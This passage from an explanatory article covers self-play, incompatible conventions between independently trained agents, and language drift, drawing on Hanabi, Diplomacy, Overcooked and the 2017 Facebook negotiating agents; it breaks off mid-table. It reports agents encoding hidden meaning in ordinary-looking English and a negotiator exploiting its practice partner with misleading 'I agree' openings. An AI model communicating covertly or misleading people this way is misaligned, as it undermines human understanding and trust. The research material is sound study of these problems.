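# Language drift and alien conventions in self-play, and anchoring to human behavior

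## Self-play, conventions and two test games

Self-play trains an artificial agent by having it practice with or against copies of itself. It requires no human teacher or record of human games, and it has produced programs that play chess, Go and poker better than people do. In those games one side's gain is the other's loss, but much of what people want from machines is cooperative, such as sharing a road or acting on a colleague's vague hint. Cooperative tasks have many workable solutions and people use only a few of them, so the copies often develop signals and habits that work among themselves but fail with everyone else. When the agents communicate in words, their language can move away from human usage, which researchers call language drift. The main remedy is anchoring, in which researchers build a model of how people behave and penalize the agent for deviating from it.

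### How agents learn

A policy is a rule that gives the probability that an agent will take each available action in a given situation. For example, a commuter's policy for wet mornings might be to take the bus 90% of the time and cycle the rest. In research on games, the rule is usually a neural network, and the situation includes past turns. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu et al., 2022) defines a policy over the whole history of what the agent has seen and what the players have done, so a hint from five turns ago can still change the next move.

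A reward is a number that scores what happened. For the commuter, it might be the minutes left for coffee before work. The agent tries to maximize its expected reward, which is the average over everything that chance and other people might do. This average depends on how other people behave, since a shortcut saves less time when many others take it. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines each player's goal as the highest expected reward given the policies of all the other players. A policy in a game with several players therefore has a separate score for each set of partners and opponents.

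Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The agent tries actions, and the training procedure raises the probability of those that led to high reward. The agent learns only from reward, without being shown the right actions.

In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. Two sisters who learn table tennis in the family garage and only ever play each other are doing roughly this. They may become very good, but they may also come to count a ball that bounces off the washing machine as in. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a network this way at the board game Diplomacy. The same network played all seven sides and learned from the results of all seven for about a million steps.

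Imitation learning, or behavioral cloning, trains a policy on records of what people did, raising the probability that the policy gives to each recorded action. It does not use reward. Paquette and colleagues first trained their Diplomacy network this way, drawing on a collection of 156,468 human games. On games outside its training data, the network matched the human player's order for a single unit 61.3% of the time when given that player's preceding orders for the turn. It matched a player's complete set of orders 23.5% of the time. A policy trained this way resembles people, including their faults. Hu and colleagues point out that the records contain mistakes, and that learning from them makes the policy worse.

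### Equilibrium and convention

Choosing which side of the road to drive on is the standard small example of coordination. *Convention for One* (2026), a short philosophy paper, uses a version adapted from the philosopher David Lewis. Two drivers each choose a side, and each receives 1 if the choices match and 0 if they do not.

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
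| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. If both drivers keep right, either one who switches alone falls from 1 to 0, so keeping right is an equilibrium, and so is keeping left. It is also an equilibrium for both drivers to toss a coin, because each then expects 1/2 whichever side he picks. That is worse for both than the other two equilibria, so an equilibrium may be a bad arrangement. Knowing that a stranger plays some equilibrium also does not reveal which one.

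A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and following it helps only if others follow it too. Most philosophers start from the account that Lewis published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lists his conditions: everyone in the group conforms to a regularity, everyone expects the others to conform, everyone prefers general conformity so long as nearly all the rest conform, and a different regularity would have worked if the group had happened to adopt it. Lewis also required that all of this be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Several later writers reject that requirement, and it is unclear what it would mean for a neural network. The rest of the account carries over to trained agents, whose conventions are also arbitrary and, once in place, give each agent a reason to keep following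 them.

Driving on the left in Britain and driving on the right in France are both excellent equilibria. But if a British driver keeps to the left in Calais, she and the French drivers all score 0, however much she has practiced at home.

In Lewis's signaling game, one player, the sender, sees which of two states the world is in and sends signal *a* or *b*. The other player, the receiver, sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both earn 1 if the act fits the state. Two codes work perfectly: *a* for the first state and *b* for the second, or the reverse. If the sender uses one code and the receiver uses the other, the receiver picks the wrong act every time. When the two states are equally likely, the receiver would do better by ignoring the signals and guessing.

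*Convention for One* defends the unusual claim that a single person can have a convention with herself. One of its cases is Kate, who often takes a pill in the middle of the night and cannot remember in the morning whether she did, so she tips the bottle over as a sign that she has. The code is arbitrary, since an upright bottle could have meant the same thing, and it serves the earlier and the later Kate equally well. A houseguest would not know the code and would stand the bottle up again. The philosopher Andrei Marmor had argued that no one can have a coordination problem with herself, because nobody is ignorant of her own past behavior. Whether or not this objection holds for people, it does not apply to copies of an agent that see different things, because each copy lacks information that the other has. A shared code lets them exchange that information, and the reward is the same whether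 or not an outsider could read the code.

### KL divergence

To say that an agent has moved away from human behavior, one needs a measure of how far apart two policies are. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions *p* and *q* over the same outcomes, the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) defines it as

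KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

where the sum runs over all outcomes *x* and ln is the natural logarithm, which makes the unit the nat. The formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and averages it, using *p* for the weights. Identical distributions give 0. An outcome to which *p* gives no probability contributes nothing. An outcome that *p* allows and *q* rules out makes the whole sum infinite.

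Suppose that visitors to an office greet the receptionist with a handshake 90% of the time and a bow 10% of the time, while a robot receptionist does each half the time. With the robot first,

KL(robot ‖ people) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

With the people first,

KL(people ‖ robot) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

Both lines use the same distributions and differ only in the weights. The robot bows often and people seldom do, so bowing gets half the weight in the robot-first version and a tenth in the people-first version.

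A robot that always shakes hands and never bows has a robot-first divergence of ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, but an infinite people-first divergence. A robot that sometimes salutes, which no visitor ever does, has an infinite robot-first divergence. Putting the agent first therefore penalizes it heavily for doing what people never do, but only lightly for dropping some of what they do. Bakhtin and colleagues put the agent first in their anchor penalty.

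### Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game in which the players win or lose together. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The two-player version works as follows.

The deck has 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two each of the 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. Each player holds five cards facing outward, so she sees her partner's hand but not her own. Together the players try to build one stack per color, from 1 up to 5. On her turn a player gives a hint, discards or plays. To give a hint, she uses one of eight shared tokens, names a color or a rank, and points out every card in her partner's hand that matches. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. A played card joins its stack if it comes next there, and otherwise the pair loses one of its three lives. After a discard or a play, she draws a new card. The game ends when the five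 stacks are complete, when the third life is gone, or after each player has taken one last turn with the deck empty. Each card on the stacks earns a point, for a maximum of 25, but a pair that loses all three lives scores 0.

Some studies waive that last rule and count the cards on the stacks anyway, so scores from different papers do not always compare.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a group can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players the color and rank of all 25 cards they need to play. People make up for this by considering why a partner chose a particular hint. Even beginners in their first game point out cards that are ready to play, and their partners play cards they have only partly identified, trusting that the hint had a purpose.

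In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured this reliance on unstated meaning. For each card a person played, they computed the chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards alone, then compared the average with the actual failure rate. Human pairs on a public Hanabi site failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal content predicted. The players' choices of hint evidently conveyed more than the hints literally stated, although the figure does not prove that the partners shared a fixed code. The gap is probably larger than it would be for people in general, because the site's community publishes a written system of conventions.

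### No-press Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each commanding a great power in Europe before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centers, and a player who controls 18 centers wins. Each province can hold one army or fleet. Every turn, the players write orders for all their units in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit may hold, move to a neighboring province or support another unit, and a fleet may also carry an army over water. All units are equally strong, so if two units move to the same province without support, both stay where they were. Each support adds one to a unit's strength, and players may support any unit, including another player's.

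A support order must exactly match the order it supports. Wizards of the Coast's *Diplomacy Rules* (2008) gives an example in which an army in Bohemia supports a move from Munich to Silesia, but the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia instead. The support fails and does not apply to any other order. In the no-press version, players may not exchange messages.

All orders are revealed at the same time, so much of the skill lies in guessing what others will order. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) gives the example of France and Germany both moving into Burgundy, from Paris and from Munich. Without support, the two armies bounce and neither gets in. If a French army in Marseilles supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and gets in. But if Italy attacks Marseilles in the same turn, the support fails and the armies bounce.

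For the many games that end in a draw, Bakhtin and colleagues use a common scoring rule that divides one point among the players in proportion to the squares of their supply center counts. A player with 10 centers facing six players with 4 each would score 100/196, or about 51%. The seven scores add up to 1, so equally skilled players average 1/7, or about 14.3%, which is the baseline for interpreting any reported Diplomacy score.

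Diplomacy players who cannot talk still communicate through their orders. Paquette and colleagues describe how a player can propose an alliance by supporting a neighbor's unit, or propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit may enter. The convoy's meaning is a convention among human players and isn't in the rules, so an agent that had only played copies of itself would have no reason to know it. Unlike in Hanabi, the players exchanging these signals are also rivals, since an ally may later become a target and only one player can win outright.

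Researchers often evaluate cooperative agents by how well they play with other agents. Fukushima and colleagues warn that this may measure how well an agent fits with machines rather than with people, and their data on Hanabi games between people and AI agents give the warning some support. People took similar risks with three different AI partners, playing cards that had a 38% to 41% chance of failing based on the literal content of the hints. The cards actually failed 14.4% to 34.4% of the time, depending on the partner, and most often with the one agent that did not reason about intent when it chose its hints.

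## Why self-play settles on conventions outsiders cannot follow

In a game between two opponents, an agent can play as oddly as possible without hurting its results. This follows from the structure of those games, and it stops being true when players gain by matching each other.

### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Two players, Row and Column, move simultaneously, and the table lists what Row wins and Column loses.

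| | Column plays *b1* | Column plays *b2* |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays *a1*** | −1 | 2 |
| **Row plays *a2*** | 1 | −3 |

If Row always makes the same choice, Column will learn it and exploit it, so she should mix her choices. When she plays *a1* with probability p, her expected payoff is 1 − 2p against *b1* and 5p − 3 against *b2*. These are equal at p = 4/7, where she loses 1/7 of a point per round on average, whatever Column does. Column can prevent her from doing better by playing *b1* with probability 5/7, so the two mixtures form an equilibrium.

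A policy is minimax if it makes the player's worst expected result as good as possible. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium consists of minimax policies. At an equilibrium, Column is already doing as well as he can against Row's policy, and his gain is her loss, so any other opponent leaves her at least as well off. Row has the worse seat in this game, but an agent that plays equilibrium policies and takes each seat half the time will average at least 0 against anybody.

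Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, explain why self-play works for Go. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, and in Go any equilibrium is safe against a human champion who had no part in the training. Two training runs may reach equilibria with quite different styles, but each guarantees the same average result.

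Even here, the guarantee only protects an agent from losing on average. Against a weak opponent, a minimax agent may win less than one that studies the opponent's mistakes. The guarantee also holds in full only after training has converged. Researchers measure how far agents are from equilibrium by exploitability, which *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the amount a player could gain if only that player switched to a best response, averaged over the players. Some self-play methods provably bring exploitability close to zero in time that grows polynomially with the number of states, but that number is astronomical in games the size of Go or Diplomacy.

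### Two conventions, then ten

The two drivers each choose side A or side B of the road. Matching on either side scores 1 and is an equilibrium.

Let p be the probability that an untrained agent chooses A. Its training partner is a copy, which also chooses A with probability p, so choosing A earns p on average and choosing B earns 1 − p. Suppose the network's random starting weights put p at 0.52. Choosing A then earns slightly more than choosing B, so training raises p. This makes A more rewarding, and p climbs to 1. If p starts at 0.48, it falls to 0 in the same way. The random starting weights therefore determine the convention, and the pair ends with a perfect score in either case.

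Agents from two separate runs do much worse together. Each is equally likely to have settled on A or B, so they match only half the time and their expected score is 1/2, the same as if they chose at random. With ten equally likely conventions, an agent still scores 1 with its own copy but matches an agent from another run only one time in ten. Real tasks often contain several such choices. If a task has three independent two-way choices and all of them must match, agents from separate runs succeed one time in eight.

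Agents from separate runs are more likely to match if training favors one convention. If each run reaches convention k with probability q_k, two such agents match with probability Σ q_k². For example, if 91% of runs reached the same convention and the rest were split equally among nine others, the agents would match about 83% of the time.

More training does not fix the mismatch. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that exploration stops in a cooperative game once the copies have found an equilibrium, because neither gains by trying anything else alone. In a zero-sum game, the agent keeps encountering new situations because it earns reward by exploiting its copy's weaknesses.

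Human mistakes also affect an agent differently in cooperative games than in competitive ones. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but receives 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative game, the agent chooses the branch where good play by both would earn 8, but the human errs and they get 1, the lowest score in the game.

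To look for arbitrary conventions, researchers usually train several agents, pair each with every other, and subtract the average score of the mixed pairs from the average that agents get with their own copies (*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, 2026). The gap is 1/2 in the two-convention game and 9/10 in the ten-convention game. A table of scores for all the pairings can also show which agents share a convention. In *ConventionPlay* (2026), which trains agents to steer partners toward higher-scoring conventions, such a table splits into clusters of policies that work with each other and fail with the rest.

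A small gap between how well agents do with their own copies and with agents from other runs is weaker evidence than a large one. As Jha and colleagues point out, every run of one algorithm might learn the same habit, such as always circling clockwise, and then the runs would cooperate well with each other but perhaps not with anyone else. The gap can also be small because the task requires no arbitrary choices. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five separate runs succeeded about as often with each other as with their own copies.

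### Learning a group's convention from a little data

Lerer and Peysakhovich treat a group's conventions as its choice of one equilibrium among many. An agent joining the group needs a policy that does well against that equilibrium. Self-play in a simulator can find an equilibrium, but the simulator contains no information about which one the group uses.

Their remedy, observationally augmented self-play, gives the agent a small set of observations of what members of the group did in particular situations. During self-play, the agent maximizes its reward plus

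λ · Σ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that its policy gives to action a in situation s, the sum runs over the observed pairs of situation and action, and λ sets the weight of the data. The second term is ordinary imitation learning. The data can be far too sparse to teach a good policy, because they only have to single out one equilibrium, and a game has far fewer equilibria than policies.

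Suppose that in the two-convention game the group plays A and the agent has seen one member do so. Let p be the agent's probability of playing A and λ the weight on the observation. If the network stores its preference for A as log-odds, reward pushes the log-odds by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 1/2. The observation pushes them by λ(1 − p), always toward A. Without the observation, training reaches A only if p starts above 1/2. With λ = 0.1, p only needs to start above about 0.36, and with λ above 1/8, training reaches A from any start.

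Below 0.36, the weight of 0.1 leaves the agent stuck at a mixture with p near 0.14, a resting point that the original game does not have. Lerer and Peysakhovich warn that a constant λ can create such points and suggest shrinking it to zero during training, although a constant λ of 1 worked in their experiments. They also prove a general version of the widening for a simplified learning rule, in which two players take turns adopting a best response. The proof covers games in which a player gains more from following a convention the more closely the partner follows it. In these games, starting the players from the observed actions never shrinks the set of starting policies that lead to the group's convention, and the right observation enlarges it.

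In the first of three simulated tests, ten agents crossed a grid to reach goals, earning 1 point for each goal and losing 5 for each collision. Across 20 runs of plain self-play, the agents settled on one of two conventions, driving on the left or driving on the right. Self-play augmented with observations needed only 20 of them, two for each agent, to learn the local rule, while imitation alone did badly on the same data.

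In the second setting, a speaker saw which of three landmarks was the goal and sent one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to go there. A code assigns a different symbol to each landmark, so there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes, and agents from separately trained pairs did poorly together. Imitation alone was enough for the speaker, who only has to memorize three pairings. It failed for the listener, who must also learn to navigate, but self-play with a modest number of observations succeeded.

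The third was a version of the Stag Hunt, in which a plant gives 1 point to whoever steps on it and a stag gives 5 to each player, but only if both step on it together. An agent that tries to hunt gets nothing if its partner has not yet learned to. No run of plain self-play found joint hunting. When given observations of hunters, the augmented method often learned to hunt, and it then scored higher than two agents trained together without data.

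The partners in all three settings were trained agents that had already settled into an equilibrium. Carroll and colleagues object that people often have not reached one, because they make mistakes. A method that searches only among equilibria may therefore find none that fits the people it observes.

### Which games let self-play transfer

Self-play has also beaten professionals at six-player poker, where the two-player guarantee does not apply. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, try to explain why some games with more than two players are safe in this way. They measure the damage that new partners can do by vulnerability, which is a player's score with her training partners minus the lowest score she could get if the others played differently:

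Vul_i(s) = u_i(s) − min u_i(s_i, s′_−i)

Here s is the set of policies from training, u_i is player i's expected score, and the minimum is taken over everything the other players might do. At an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, vulnerability is 0. In the two-convention game, it is 1, the whole score.

MacQueen and Wright compare a game with a polymatrix game, in which each player plays a separate two-player game against every other player, uses the same policy in all of these games, and adds up the results. If the payoffs in each pair also add up to a constant, each two-player game is like a zero-sum game, but a player can still be unsafe. In their three-player example, one player can relax or defend, while the other two can attack her or each other. If she relaxes and the other two attack each other, nobody gains by changing strategy alone. But if both attack her while she relaxes,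 she loses twice the value of an attack.

The theory therefore needs two numbers. The first, δ, is the largest difference between the real payoffs and those of the nearby polymatrix game. The second, γ, is the most that a player could gain by deviating within any one of the pair contests while the game as a whole is at equilibrium. For n players, MacQueen and Wright prove that

Vul_i ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ

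so self-play transfers well when both numbers are small. The proof covers a broad class of self-play algorithms, including ones that do not reach an ordinary equilibrium. Copies that train together can come to correlate their moves, as drivers do at a traffic light, and new partners have no access to that light. The bound includes the cost of losing it.

MacQueen and Wright trained 900 sets of policies for three-player Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards and two rounds of betting, and looked at the part of the game that these policies reach. There, δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, which gives a bound on vulnerability of about 0.026. On average, the bound was 2.5 times the actual vulnerability. They conjecture that full-scale Texas hold 'em behaves similarly, but it is too large for them to check.

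They also ran the analysis on Tiny Hanabi, a three-player toy game. The first player alone sees whether the randomly dealt hand is A or B. She sends one of two signals, and everyone scores 1 if the other two players both pick the action that fits the hand, and 0 otherwise. In 30 self-play runs, some agents learned one code and some the reverse, and agents with opposite codes failed when they played together. The measured vulnerability was about 1, the maximum. The closest polymatrix game found gives everyone 0.5 whatever happens, so δ was 0.5, γ was about 0, and the bound was also 1. The bound is only an upper limit, so a high value does not prove that self-play will fail, but here the measured vulnerability was about as high.

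### DORA, a Diplomacy agent trained without human data

Diplomacy lets researchers test the theory with and without a need for cooperation, under almost the same rules. In a popular two-player variant, France plays Austria on the full map, and the game is zero-sum. The seven-player game is also zero-sum overall, but players have to cooperate with some of the others for a time to make progress.

Bakhtin and colleagues built an agent called DORA that learned both versions from scratch. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a turn, so DORA cannot consider them all. One neural network proposes a few dozen sets of orders for each player, and another estimates how good the resulting positions would be. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, then searches for new orders that would do better against it. Both networks learn from the result. The equilibrium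 computation is proven to converge only in the two-player game.

DORA played 26 matches of that game against five strong humans, ranked between 1st and 29th on a Diplomacy site. They could practice against it as often as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 matches as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side, for a raw average of 87%.

Because there were so few games, Bakhtin and colleagues removed some of the luck by correcting for DORA's own random choices. Suppose Row in the table above plans to play *a1* 60% of the time and Column plays *b2*. Her plan is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0. If she happens to draw *a1* and wins 2 points, those points are luck, and they subtract them. With this correction, DORA averaged 78%.

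DORA had not reached the minimax policy. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained agents solely to beat DORA, the best agent won 90.5% of its games, or 85.8% when DORA searched for additional moves during play. So DORA beat people because it had converged further than they had, not because it had the full minimax guarantee.

Each test of the seven-player game placed one agent among six copies of another, with a scoring rule that gives equally skilled players an average of 14.3%. The opponents included SearchBot, an earlier agent that combines a network trained on human games with a search for an equilibrium at each turn. A human-started agent was also trained, beginning self-play with networks trained on human games.

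| One agent, among six copies of: | SearchBot | DORA | Human-started agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SearchBot** | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| **DORA** | 11.0% | 7.5% and 3.2% (two seeds) | 2.2% |
| **Human-started agent** | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

SearchBot did very badly among DORAs, but DORA was also below average among SearchBots. A difference in skill could explain either result alone but not both, because the more skillful agent should have scored above the 14.3% average among copies of the other. Two DORA runs with different random seeds give a cleaner comparison because they used the same training method. One run scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, and the reverse pairing gave 3.2%.

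The game's support orders are a likely mechanism. Since a support must match the move exactly, two allies attacking a third player must agree on which of them moves and which supports. Either arrangement is stable in a population that uses it, as in the two-convention game, and the seven-player game contains a great many such choices. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude more cautiously that their results are consistent with several incompatible equilibria, and two DORA runs are too few to show how many there are. Skill still helps when conventions differ, since one DORA scored 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, the weaker network that Paquette and colleagues trained on human games.

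The human-started agent had by far the best score among SearchBots, but it kept that advantage only while its creators held it close to its starting point. It scored 36.3% after 50,000 training updates and 28.4% after 300,000 when the network that proposes moves stayed frozen in its human-trained state during self-play. When that network could also learn, the agent scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000. Self-play moved the agent away from human play even though it had started from human data. The later agent Diplodocus counters this drift with an anchor penalty.

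### Cooking with people in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested the same idea with human partners in a purely cooperative game, a version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks place three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it for 20 points, as many times as they can before time runs out.

For each of five kitchens, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people and used imitation learning to train two separate models of a human player. They used one as the training partner for a reinforcement learning agent and the other as a stand-in for a person in the tests. Self-play agents did excellently with copies of themselves but much worse with the stand-in, and they often failed to match an agent that simply imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did far better.

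Carroll and colleagues then paired each of 60 people with one of three agents. The agent trained with the human model beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly equaled the best of them in the other two. The difference was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation. They suggest that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them. In one kitchen, these agents used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In another, they moved in only one direction around a central counter and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

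These habits look like conventions, but an agent can fail with a new partner simply because it never saw the situations that partner creates. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons. The button lights a numbered bulb, and whether the number is odd or even tells Bob which animal it is. Alice and Bob don't need to agree on a code, since every button sends the right message. Self-play agents still fail with strangers, because Bob has only ever seen the few bulbs his own Alice used.

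Gessler and colleagues tested how much of the trouble in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar positions. They trained ten agents per kitchen by self-play, but started many of the training games from positions that had come up in games between different agents. Each agent still practiced only with itself, so no two could develop a shared convention. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, ordinary self-play agents averaged 163 points with their copies and 59 with each other. Agents trained from the varied starting positions averaged 184 and 140. In another kitchen, the gap between the two averages fell from 61 points to 8. Much of what looked like a clash of conventions in Overcooked was therefore unfamiliarity, which also makes Carroll and colleagues' result weaker evidence about conventions.

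Carroll and colleagues suggested that training an agent on arbitrary kitchens might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. Jha and colleagues later tested this by training an agent through self-play on kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ of them. Eighty people then played with it and with rival agents in two kitchens it had not trained in. It outscored self-play agents that had trained in those kitchens. It scored lower than the best specialized method, but people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and it bumped into them less often.

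In the original Overcooked, both cooks can see everything, so neither needs to tell the other anything. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which only one cook can see which soup to make. In the simplest of these, self-play agents scored an average of 154 with their own copies and −55 with agents from other runs. Varied starting positions raised the score with agents from other runs only to −17. The agents had invented codes, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter to indicate the recipe. With a partner from another run, they stood still or repeatedly delivered the wrong soup.

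## How a human language drifts under reward

The Overcooked agents invented a code out of ingredients because they had no language. Researchers can skip that stage by training agents on human text first, so they start with English, and then letting them practice together for reward. But English words are conventions too, and most rewards don't depend on whether the agents keep to them.

### The referential game

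In a referential game, one player describes something so that another can pick it out. It is Lewis's signaling game with more to describe and more ways of describing it. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, built one from 10,000 cartoon scenes about two characters, Mike and Jenny. A round has four steps:

1. Both players see the same two scenes, but only the speaker knows which one is the target.
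2. The speaker sends a message.
3. The listener reads the message and picks a scene.
4. The speaker earns 1 if the pick is right and −1 if it is wrong.

The speaker learns from these rewards by trial and error, while the listener learns more directly because it receives the right answer after each pick.

One of the speakers in the study started with no language, only 100 arbitrary symbols. On the harder pairs of scenes, the listener that had trained with it picked the target 98% of the time. People who read its messages were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

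The formula for the expected reward shows why success with the listener says so little about English. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, write it as

Σ p(o) · I(m | o) · E(a | m) · R(o, a)

where o is what the speaker sees, m is the message, a is what the listener does, I and E are the policies of the speaker and the listener, and the sum runs over all combinations. The reward R depends on o and a but not on m. If both policies swap the words "dog" and "cat", the same terms appear in the sum in a different order and the total stays the same.

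Agents that start with some English can therefore still lose it. In a small game that Jacob and colleagues analyze, the speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The listener presses one of two buttons, and the pair succeeds if it presses red for the triangle or blue for the square. Let s be the probability that the speaker sends the right English message and l the probability that the listener presses the button named. The pair succeeds with probability

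s · l + (1 − s)(1 − l)

because two errors cancel out. The slope of this expression with respect to l is 2s − 1, so if the speaker is wrong more than half the time, reward trains the listener to disobey. Jacob and colleagues prove that the pair ends up with the reversed code whenever s + l starts below 1.

Suppose the listener has learned from people and presses the button it is told to 70% of the time, while the untrained speaker names the right button 20% of the time. They succeed in 38% of rounds at first and in all of them after training, but by then the listener presses blue whenever it reads "push red". If the speaker had started at 40%, the same training would have led both to use the words with their English meanings.

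### Drift in form, meaning and use

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a language can drift, and each needs its own measure.

Drift in form makes text ungrammatical or repetitive. In one study, researchers trained a network to write English captions and then rewarded it for the listener's success. For one scene, it produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. The researchers measured this kind of drift by the log probability that a general model of English assigned to the messages, which averaged about −9 for the original captioner and −442 after the reward training.

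When meaning drifts, the grammar stays the same but the words refer to different things. Another speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground, and it used "tree" for "ground" in other messages too. A general model of English will not catch this, since tents can be in trees. Lazaridou and colleagues instead measured the probability that a model assigns to the message as a description of the picture when it also takes the picture as input.

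Drift in use is the hardest to detect, because the sentence can be grammatical and true. If a couple agree that "it's getting late" means "rescue me from this conversation," they are still speaking perfect English, but the other guests will hear only a remark about the time. In one test round, the speaker wrote "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes. A person could only guess which scene was meant, but the listener picked the right one. The two networks evidently used the sentence to convey something more, perhaps the color of the hat or even the brightness of the image.

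To isolate this third kind of drift, Lazaridou and colleagues let a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene, so neither form nor meaning could drift. When reward trained only the part of the speaker that chooses a caption, the speaker's own listener identified the target 88% of the time, and people did so 92% of the time. When reward also trained the networks that both agents use to process the pictures, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. The researchers measure drift in use as the gap between the listener's accuracy and people's.

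### The negotiating agents of 2017

Drift became briefly famous three years earlier through a Facebook study of haggling. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) had two agents divide five to seven books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. (The first author is the computer scientist Mike Lewis, who also worked on the two-button analysis, not the philosopher David Lewis.) Each agent had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points. When one agent declared a deal, each separately stated its terms, and both scored 0 if their answers differed or if they gave up.

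Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they then trained it by reinforcement learning in practice negotiations. They kept its practice partner fixed as a copy of the imitating network, because the language had diverged from English when they updated both agents. They also made one imitation update on the human dialogues after every four reward updates.

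Against the imitating network, the reward-trained agent averaged 7.1 points to its opponent's 4.2. When it also simulated how the conversation might continue after each of ten possible replies, it averaged 8.3 to 4.2. Against people, this version scored 4.6 to their 4.2, but only 57.2% of its negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 76.5% for the imitating network. People often chose to walk away with nothing rather than give in to a partner that kept repeating its demand.

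Some drift remained despite the safeguards. The agent learned to open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counteroffer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that such openings usually came at the end of the human dialogues, when the partner seldom kept bargaining, so the agent learned that they worked on the fixed, simulated partner. Training with that partner kept the agent's English readable, but the partner had exploitable habits that people did not share.

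Press reports gave a different account. At the end of July 2017, IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* reported that the company had shut down an AI engine after it started speaking to itself in a made-up language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), which mocked the coverage, reported that an Australian television channel had called it an "artificial intelligence emergency". The exchanges that newspapers reprinted, including one line that began "balls have zero to", were drift in form.

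The paper had already described the divergence and the fix in June. Facebook's announcement of the research, *Deal or no deal*, also explains that the second model stayed fixed because the agents otherwise developed their own language for negotiating. Mike Lewis said the chats were ended because "our interest was having bots who could talk to people", a remark The Independent reprinted with the correction that nobody had panicked. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI* (2017) adds that the researchers had only reprogrammed the agents, and that co-author Dhruv Batra publicly criticized the reports.

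### A translation game that measures drift

In a negotiation, it is hard to say what a garbled message should have been. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a game in which every message has a known correct version. The first agent translates a French sentence into English, and the second translates that English into German without seeing the French. The first agent's reward is the log probability that the second assigns to the correct German sentence, so the English affects the reward only through how well it helps the second agent translate.

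Lee and colleagues first trained the two agents separately on translations of TED talks, then together on captions in all three languages for 30,000 photographs. They scored the English and the German with BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

They tried two additions to the reward. The first, the log probability of the English message under a language model (a network trained to predict English text), rewards messages that look like English. The second, visual grounding, rewards messages from which a separate network can pick out the photograph that the caption describes. The ranges in the table cover four versions of the language model, trained on different texts.

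| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| **Before joint training** | 27.2 | 16.3 |
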